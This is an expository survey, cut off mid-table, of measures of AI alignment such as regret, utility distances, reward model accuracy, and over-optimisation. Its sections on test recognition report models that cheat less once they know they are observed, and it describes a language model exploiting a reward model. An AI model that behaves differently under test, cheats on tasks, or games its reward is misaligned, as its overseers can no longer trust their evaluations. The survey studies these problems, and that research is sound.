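Agents with similar preferences can still reach a poor outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the person who claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and the correlation between them over all pairs of claims is about 0.99. But each does better by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, even though they would get 100 each if both claimed 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches its maximum.

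Small individual mistakes can also add up to a large joint loss. Suppose two agents can each play A, B or C. If both play A, each gets 1, and A is always the best reply. Against an agent that plays B, playing A earns 0.0100, B earns 0.0099 and C earns nothing. If both play B, each has a capability of 0.99, because it gets 99% of what it could have got given the other's move, but together they get less than 1% of what was available.

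For this reason, Sourbut and colleagues measure cooperation separately. If all agents are individually rational, their collective capability is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint result that they recover. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection is worth 1 each and mutual cooperation 3, agents that average 2 have a collective capability of 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on whether they reached that result through communication, binding commitments, norms or institutions.

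An actual loss can have several causes at once, as with the two self-driving cars that choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road:

| First car's road | Second car's road | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

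Each car prefers the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers lose 5 compared with the best total. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront road and the loss would disappear. If the cars kept their aims but took turns on the autobahn, the passengers' total would average 8, recovering 3 of the 5. The two remedies separately recover more than the whole loss when added together, so there is no unique way to divide the loss between misalignment and poor coordination.

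Even perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly may not produce the best total for their principals. Suppose two people plan a trip together. The mountains are worth 6 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the coast is worth 2 to the first and 4 to the second. The mountains have the higher total, 7 compared with 6. The first person's agent has the same utilities as the first person. The second person's agent has the same preferences as the second person, but its utilities are three times as large. The agents' totals are then 6 + 3 = 9 for the mountains and 2 + 12 = 14 for the coast, so agents that maximise their joint utility choose the coast.

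Tripling one agent's utilities leaves its individual alignment at 1, but it changes how much weight that agent's principal gets when the agents compromise. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and cooperative agents always reach a Pareto-optimal result, where no principal could do better without another doing worse. To guarantee the best total for the principals, the agents' utilities must also have the same relative sizes as their principals'. In 100,000 simulated games, principals could lose out when these sizes didn't match, even if misalignment and the agents' own joint loss were both zero.

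Every measure that compares one agent with one principal has this weakness, whether it uses utility functions, normalised regret or rankings of policies. These measures all remove differences of scale, which is correct for a single pair but discards information that matters for a group. An evaluator who approves each agent separately would also miss the prisoner's dilemma. Calculating the principals' total loss would detect both problems, but it requires deciding how to compare one person's utility with another's.

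### Inferring aims from behaviour

If alignment and capability can vary independently, different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour. The table gives four explanations for an agent that picks outcome 0 from the 101 outcomes.

| Explanation | Capability | Individual alignment |
|---|---|---|
| It has Agent X's utilities and maximises them | 1 | 0.83 |
| It has the opposite of the principal's utilities and maximises them | 1 | 0 |
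| It has the principal's utilities and always picks the worst option | 0 | 1 |
| It has no preferences and picks outcome 0 out of habit | 1 | 0.5 |

Regret is 1 in every case. Individual alignment takes values from 0 to 1, depending on an assumption that the choice itself can't confirm.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that more observation does not solve this problem. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, possibly badly. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would turn the first into the second. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the person is perfectly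 rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Another is that the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite, and a third is that the person has no preferences at all. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and cannot get them from behaviour alone.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume that people are either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. If a Boltzmann-rational person picks one option over another 73% of the time, the difference in utility multiplied by a rationality parameter is about 1. The difference is therefore about 1 if the parameter is 1, and about 0.1 if the parameter is 10. When the same parameter applies to every choice, its value affects only the unit of utility. But if the person is more careless about some choices than others, an observer who assumes a single value can misjudge which choices matter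 most to them.

Skalse and Abate found that even very mild errors in such assumptions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This can happen with potential shaping when the observer has the wrong discount factor. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.91 will treat any shaping calculated with 0.91 as harmless. If the true value is 0.90, each arrival in a state with potential Φ leaves 0.01Φ that doesn't cancel. With a potential of 1,000, this adds a reward of 10 per visit, which could be larger than all the real rewards.

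Beliefs add a further ambiguity, even for perfectly rational agents. Demski cites a result by Jeffrey and Bolker that changes in probabilities can be offset by changes in utilities, leaving every choice the same. In a simplified example, a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance of a flood. A barrier would be worth 50 in a flood and would cost 2 in a dry year, so the homeowner compares 0.1 × 50 = 5 with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and buys it. A neighbour thinks the chance is 50%, but values the barrier at 10 in a flood and its cost at 3.6 in a dry year, and so compares the same two numbers. If all their other utilities differ in the same proportions, the two will agree about every choice that depends on a flood. Demski sees this as a reason for policy alignment, which needs only the combination of probability and utility that determines choices.

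Identifiability is the biggest problem for comparisons of utility functions, because they require the agent's utilities as well as the principal's. Rankings of policies have the same problem if the evaluator has to infer the agent's ranking from what it does. Regret is less affected, but it still requires the principal's utility function. When the principal is a person, someone has to infer that function from choices or statements that may contain mistakes. But observers know a lot about people besides their choices, and according to Demski, Armstrong is optimistic that such knowledge will make it possible to infer human values.

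### People who may have no utility function

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people may have no utility function to infer, because some of their values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. Philosophers often illustrate this with someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If the two careers had equal utility for that person, an extra $100 a year for the musician would settle the choice. For most people in this position it wouldn't, so they neither prefer one career nor regard the two as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility, and they argue that people often construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons when they have to choose.

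This objection affects all three kinds of measure, because each starts from U_H. Comparisons of rankings are the easiest to adapt, since an evaluator can leave out the pairs that the person can't rank. To adapt regret, an evaluator could calculate it for each of several utility functions that fit the person's firm preferences and report the range. If the person can't rank the two careers, the regret for an adviser who recommends music might range from 0 to 1, which is accurate but not much help in choosing an adviser.

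The agent may not have a utility function. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, but acknowledges that this is rarely true in practice. AI systems built on neural networks may have preferences that go in circles or change with context. The paper defends the assumption partly by arguing that if delegating every decision to a transparent, rational agent requires near-perfect alignment, delegating every decision to an opaque one will be no easier.

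Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. An evaluator would then check whether an assistant meets the standards for its role, much as a professional body assesses a doctor, without having to infer anyone's utility function. The proposal leaves open how to compare two assistants that fall short in different ways.

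## Whether a measurement in one setting holds in another

An evaluator usually measures an agent in a test and then relies on the result in another setting. There, the agent may have different options, its actions may have different chances of success, or the task may be worded differently. The agent may also behave differently in the test because it recognises that it is being tested. Any of these differences can make a measurement that was accurate in the test misleading about the new setting.

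### Removing an option

When all 101 outcomes are available, Agent X picks outcome 0 and the principal loses everything. Without outcome 0, X has exactly the principal's utilities for the rest, so it picks outcome 100 and is harmless. Agent Y causes no loss as long as outcome 100 is available. Without outcome 100, Y's preferences are the exact opposite of the principal's, and Y picks outcome 0. The table gives regret and correlation over the available outcomes only.

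| Unavailable | X picks | Normalised regret with X | Correlation with X | Y picks | Normalised regret with Y | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 100 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Outcome 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Outcome 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Both | 99 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 |

The correlations change by at most about 0.06, while regret switches between its lowest and highest values. Without outcome 0 in the test, regret would be zero for both agents. Testers often have good reason to leave out the most dangerous option, but X would then pass the test and cause a total loss as soon as that option was available again.

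Worst-case regret is more reliable when outcomes are removed, because it already covers every switch the agent would accept. With all 101 outcomes available, it is 1 for X and 0.9999 for Y, so the evaluator can see a problem with both. If it were 0.05, no removal could make the principal lose more than 5% of the original range. This limit does not apply to options that become available only after the test.

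### Changing the probabilities

Regret can also change when every option stays available. The owner of the can-collecting robot counts a rescue as −3, and one of the agents counts it as −1. If half of all searches on a low battery end in a rescue, both prefer to recharge and regret is zero. If a better battery lowers that chance to 40%, the owner would still recharge, but the agent now searches all the time. This is worth 10.1 to the owner instead of 13.8, so the owner is worse off with the better battery.

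The owner prefers to recharge when the chance of a rescue is above about 20%, and the agent only when it is above about 43%. Tests at 10% and 50% would therefore both show zero regret, even though the agent would choose wrongly at most of the values in between. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0.24 at both 50% and 40%, so in this case measuring it at 50% would have revealed the disagreement before it caused any regret.

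### Distances and the environment

EPIC's bound on regret holds for any transition probabilities, but it does not hold if a chosen policy takes a transition to which the evaluator gave no weight. In the example with 101 outcomes, giving outcome 0 no weight would put Agent X at distance 0 from the principal, because outcome 0 would no longer affect the score. X could still choose that outcome.

In the maze experiment, the measured distance between the Mirage reward function and the true reward was about 8,000 times as large with mixed coverage as with expert coverage alone. Gleave and colleagues point out that testing a trained policy has the same weakness, because any method that treats a reward model as a black box can make predictions only about the steps it has visited.

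Comparisons of utility functions often give every state and action equal weight by default. One objection is that real agents visit only a small fraction of conceivable states. Most conceivable arrangements of cars never occur on any road, for example, so agreement about them is weak evidence of agreement about driving. On this view, two utility functions are close only if they give similar expected utilities over the futures that will actually happen. Supporters reply that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics, and that agreement across most states is evidence that two reward functions will also agree in new situations.

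The objection is right about what determines the loss, but setting realistic weights would again require predicting the agent's policy. Equal weights avoid that prediction but give outcome 0 less than 1% of the total weight, even though X always picks it.

STARC metrics do use the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a meaningful limitation, because an evaluator can estimate a STARC distance from samples of the environment, and can use the deployment environment if it differs from the training one. This works if the evaluator can sample the deployment environment in advance. Otherwise, a distance that was correct for the training environment may be far off for deployment. For example, the two opposed reward functions from earlier both give 1,000 for completing a search on a low battery and subtract 1,000 for a rescue. The STARC distance between them is 1 when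 the two results are equally likely, but about 0.01 when the chance of a rescue is 40%.

Skalse and colleagues also analyse a family of distances that, like EPIC, remove potential shaping but ignore the environment. They prove that if the agent would accept a switch from policy π₁ to policy π₂, then

J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂) ≤ U × ‖R_H‖₂ × d

where d is the distance and ‖R_H‖₂ is the size of the principal's rewards. The same constant U works for all transition probabilities and starting states. This extends the earlier result for EPIC, which covered only the two parties' best policies. Like EPIC's, the guarantee is weaker than STARC's because it depends on the size of the rewards. If the rewards have a size of 1,000, U is 10 and d is 0.001, the loss could be as large as 10. For the robot's owner, whose best and worst policies are only about 5 apart, that rules out nothing.

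### Changing the wording

Language models can respond to differences that don't affect anyone's payoff. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) divide a decision problem into payoff-relevant features x and all other features z. In a loan application, x might include income and credit history, while z includes biographical details and the tone of the text. A model is aligned in a given situation if its probability distribution over actions has zero regret.

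If only one distribution is best for a given x, an aligned model must choose it however the problem is worded, so a model that chooses differently under two wordings has positive regret under at least one of them. Evaluators can therefore detect misalignment if they know which features matter to the principal, even if they don't know how much each one matters. The argument fails when several choices are equally good, because a model can then vary its choice with the wording and still have zero regret.

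Dong and colleagues tested four language models on seven simple economic games, each with 40 wordings that left the payoffs unchanged. They fitted one linear regression to predict a model's choices from the payoffs under some of the wordings, and another under a held-out wording. They then compared the two regressions on new data from the held-out wording. For each regression, they took the distribution of predicted choices paired with actual ones, and they measured the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference in average that any score between 0 and 1 can have under the two distributions.

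A distance of 0 would mean the two regressions made equivalent predictions. The mean distance was 0.349. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.525 for both the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money, and the trust game, in which players decide how far to rely on a partner. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the overall mean from 0.373 to 0.326. The effect varied a lot between games. The distance fell by 80% in games with an explicit payoff table but rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, came close to the best of the other results in the three games where Dong and colleagues tried it.

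These distances probably overstate the problem. In the same experiments, using a regression fitted to other wordings increased the typical prediction error by only a few per cent. The researchers sorted predictions into 20 bins before calculating the total variation distance, so a small shift could move many predictions into a different bin. A separate comparison gives better evidence that wording mattered. Adding the wording to the payoffs explained a further 7.6% of the variation in choices when the models did not use step-by-step reasoning, and 3.4% when they did. All the models were old or small by late 2026.

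The differences also may not all have been signs of misalignment. The largest distances came from games about fairness, cooperation and trust, where a principal might accept several answers or care about the wording. For example, someone could reasonably want to share more with a colleague than with a stranger, even if the payoffs are the same.

Passing the test would prove less than failing it. Dong and colleagues warn that the absence of differences "does not certify alignment", because the regression may be too simple to detect them. A regression on average choices would miss the difference between a model that always gives away half the money and one that gives away everything half the time and nothing otherwise. A perfectly consistent agent can also be harmful. Under every wording, Agent X picks outcome 0 and Agent Y picks outcome 100. The test would not show what Y does when outcome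 100 is missing, because removing it changes the payoffs.

Other evaluations are more useful if the model ignores how a decision problem is worded. Its scores under the tested wordings will then carry over to new wordings, provided the mix of decision problems stays the same.

### Agents that recognise a test

An aligned agent's choice also shouldn't depend on whether a task is a test. Suppose an agent picks outcome 100 when it recognises a test and outcome 0 otherwise. Its regret is 0 in every test it recognises and 1 in use, and repeating the same test doesn't reveal the problem. Results can also be distorted when the agent recognises only some tests. If it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them.

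Language models can often distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models. For each one, a simple classifier given the model's internal activity on a test prompt and a deployment prompt would identify which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap, a difference in how often they go along with requests, of more than 1%. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test could make a model behave better, because someone is testing it, or worse, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

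Both companies with the strongest public models reported on this problem in November 2026. Anthropic reviewed the internal activity of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for cases where recognising a test shaped a choice. It found more signs of such recognition than in the model's recent predecessors. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

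An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

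OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A test can therefore overstate or understate how badly a model behaves in real use, and an evaluator who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell which.

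Developers often check what a model writes for signs that it has recognized a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model's output mentions that it might be in a test during evaluations and during ordinary use. The report adds that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test.

This problem affects regret and every other measure based on observed choices. It doesn't affect a comparison of two utility functions that the evaluator can read directly, such as when both are written as formulas. Nobody can yet read a language model's utility function this way. An evaluator who infers it from behaviour in tests has the same problem as one who measures regret.

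### What a claim about deployment requires

A comparison of utility functions supports a claim about deployment only if it covers every option the agent might choose there. If it does, the 2ε bound holds regardless of which outcomes are available and how likely each one is. A distance based on averages supports such a claim only if it gives enough weight to every step the agent might take and is small compared with what the principal can gain or lose in the new environment.

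Comparing rankings requires both reward functions, the deployment environment's transition probabilities, and a value for the constant in STARC's guarantee. The guarantee may require the two functions to be extremely close. For a one-off choice among 101 outcomes, the constant that always works is about 14, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% of the principal's range would require a distance below 0.0035, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999975.

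Regret needs the deployment environment's options and probabilities, as well as evidence that the agent behaves there as it did in the test. If the payoffs are the same in both settings, the definition of total variation distance gives a simple limit:

normalised regret in deployment ≤ normalised regret in the test + δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the agent's choices in the two settings. If regret was 0.02 in the test and δ is 0.05, it is at most 0.07 in deployment. The mean of 0.349 from the economic games can't serve as δ, because it compares regressions instead of the models' choices.

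In a task with many steps, δ has to cover whole runs. An agent whose behaviour differs by 1% at each of 100 steps can have a δ of about 0.63, since the chance of no difference in all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Estimating δ requires data from deployment. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use, which will help with common kinds of behaviour, but rare failures are much harder to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". An agent that causes a disaster in one task in a million has about a 90% chance of completing its first 100,000 tasks without one.

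## What evaluators of reward models and AI systems can measure

Developers of language models use both kinds of measure. They check how often a reward model agrees with people about which response is better, which is quick. They also test the language model trained on the reward model's scores, which takes much longer but is closer to what they care about. A reward model that usually agrees with people can still produce a poor language model.

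### How developers train and use a reward model

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and train it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

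P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

For example, a reward difference of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance of preferring the better response. This chance depends only on the difference, so the comparisons leave an added constant undetermined for each prompt, which is harmless here.

Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers change the language model itself to maximise

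average reward − τ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The penalty τ discourages the model from shifting toward responses that the reward model may score wrongly. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula for the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

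A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, accuracy compares two rankings without training a policy, so it belongs with the measures of what the parties want. The quality of the trained language model, like regret, depends on a policy.

Suppose the principal uses the utility functions of agents X and Y as reward models for the 101 outcomes. X's function ranks 98% of pairs correctly, and Y's ranks 2% correctly. If the principal draws 16 outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it loses an average of 0.15 with X's function and 0.75 with Y's, compared with the best of the 16. The more accurate function is therefore the better reward model for best-of-16 sampling, but it is the worse one for training that finds the highest-scoring outcome overall, because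 X's function then leads to outcome 0.

### How well accuracy predicts results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

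They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result across the seven sets. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the reward model's choice mattered less. The correlation may therefore not hold for stronger language models.

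Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO training. The best-of-16 results in the table come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
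|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with familiar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

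The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but could not rank the decent ones. Among the nine in the top row, the best training result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about 0.72, but it falls to about 0.21 without the worst one.

The reward models based on Llama scored highest on the benchmark and were best at picking responses, yet training on them improved the language model very little. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a fairly small difference in lineage seems to matter. High scores on other benchmarks didn't guarantee improvement from training either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using that reward model itself.

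Researchers had raised similar doubts earlier. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different proportions of the preferences. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that training on each proxy achieved:

[J_H(π) − J_H(π₀)] / [J_H(π*) − J_H(π₀)]

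Here π₀ is the original language model, π is the one optimised for the proxy, and π* is the one optimised in the same way for the true reward. If their values are 2, 5 and 6, optimising for the proxy achieved 75% of the possible improvement. The remaining 25% is a form of normalised regret that uses the original model's value as the reference instead of the worst attainable value.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, comparing very good responses with middling ones was more informative, probably because PPO moves the language model further towards the top of the ranking. An evaluator can therefore improve the prediction by testing a reward model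 on the kind of responses that optimisation will produce.

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that reward model benchmarks do not accurately predict how well models trained with those reward models perform. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model's low training error does not guarantee low regret.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use in training if it gives likely responses almost the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, where reward variance is the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the language model's own responses. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the current average, so if all the likely responses score about the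 same, there is little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

To test this, they used one reward model as the true reward and trained five proxies for it. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but gave the responses closer scores, which lowered its variance. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that the lower variance would not just reflect a difference in units. The low-variance version was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of rounds of training, one proxy even worked better than the true reward.

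After one round of training, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on the language model's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to make accuracy misleading. With longer training, the proxies' advantage shrank, and the true reward could start to fall.

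The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every language model. But best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

Some errors in a reward function can even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a best response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. In their simplest model, each response gains weight at a rate of

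probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the language model starts with a 0.1% chance of giving the best response and a 10% chance of giving the mediocre one. The average reward is −0.818. The best response gains weight at a rate of 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018, and the mediocre one at 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.16, about 90 times as fast. The language model soon gives the mediocre response almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response gains weight.

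Scoring the mediocre response at −1 widens the utility gap, but the principal loses less when training time is limited. With unlimited training, the system chooses the best response with or without this change, so regret is zero.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it to follow both.

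They also designed a version of accuracy that doesn't penalise a reward model for ranking a worse response above a better one if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. Training will not make such a response more likely, so the error is harmless. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

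### Over-optimisation

When developers optimise a reward model's score for long enough, the score can keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold reward followed two simple formulas:

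best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the gold reward under best-of-N sampling is 0.79 at N = 16 and peaks at 1.00 when d is 2.5, or N is about 1,400. At N = 22,000 it has fallen to 0.96, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

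Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve responses and to over-optimise them. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A language model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The pattern also occurs in commercial-scale work. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model exploited a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer responses, but response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models did about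 equally well on three benchmarks, and reward rose steadily in training with both. One of the resulting language models kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement is at most

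σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 7.6. A KL divergence above 7.6 then can't raise the limit, which is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of using more data, up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. When the labels had no random errors, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. Log M itself fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the reward grows slowly than that it grows as the square root of log M.

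### Training for low regret

Developers can also change what they optimise. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true rewards lie within some distance δ of the reward model's scores. They look for the policy with the smallest possible regret under the worst such rewards:

minimise over π: max over r of [max over β of J_r(β) − J_r(π)]

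where β is the policy that would have been best if r had been known. An older approach, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the policy's worst-case value instead.

Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and its errors add up to at most 1. The table compares three ways of choosing how often to give each response.

| What the policy optimises | Probabilities | Value if the scores are right | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
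|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Optimising worst-case value splits the probability evenly between the top two responses. This limits the loss if either is overrated, but forgoes a lot of reward if the top response is as good as it looks, or better. Optimising worst-case regret keeps more of the probability on the top response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the policy that optimises worst-case regret always does at least as well on the true rewards as the one that optimises worst-case value.

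In practice, the method adds a bonus to the reward of promising responses that the language model rarely gives, and allows for larger errors as the model moves away from its starting point. In a test on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, with a separate reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for GRPO (another common algorithm), and 0.79 for the method based on worst-case value.

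A simpler version of the method reached only 1.17, so the details matter. Some over-optimisation also remained, since at the peak the training reward had risen by 2.53, much more than the gold reward. The method has yet to be shown to work on large models and with human judgements. Developers also need to know when to stop training, which was easy here because the researchers could see the gold reward.

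### Utility functions fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers have also tried to measure what language models prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so, then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness in the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and a utility function described their choices better. In open-ended questions, larger models also picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more often.

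If people judge the same outcomes, an evaluator can compare the model's fitted utilities with theirs and calculate a correlation or an individual alignment score. Predicting what the model will do in a real task is harder. Suppose a researcher offers Agent X pairs drawn from the 101 outcomes and fits the function k/100. The function correctly predicts 98% of X's choices, but it wrongly predicts that X will pick outcome 100 from the full menu, so it misses the total loss X causes.

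A good fit to pairwise choices is weak evidence about regret. A better test would use the fitted utility function to predict choices in tasks not used in the fitting, then calculate how much the principal loses where the predictions are wrong. The tasks should include large menus and real actions, because what a model says about an outcome may differ from what it does when it can bring that outcome about. The result could still depend on the wording of the task or on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

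### Failure rates and losses

Many behavioural tests report how often an AI system does something bad. This rate does not measure regret, because it leaves out how large the loss from each bad action is. The table compares three invented agents. Losses are on a scale where 1 is the worst possible for a task.

| Agent | What goes wrong | Rate of bad actions | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
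| A | A loss of 0.01 in 3% of tasks | 3% | 0.0003 |
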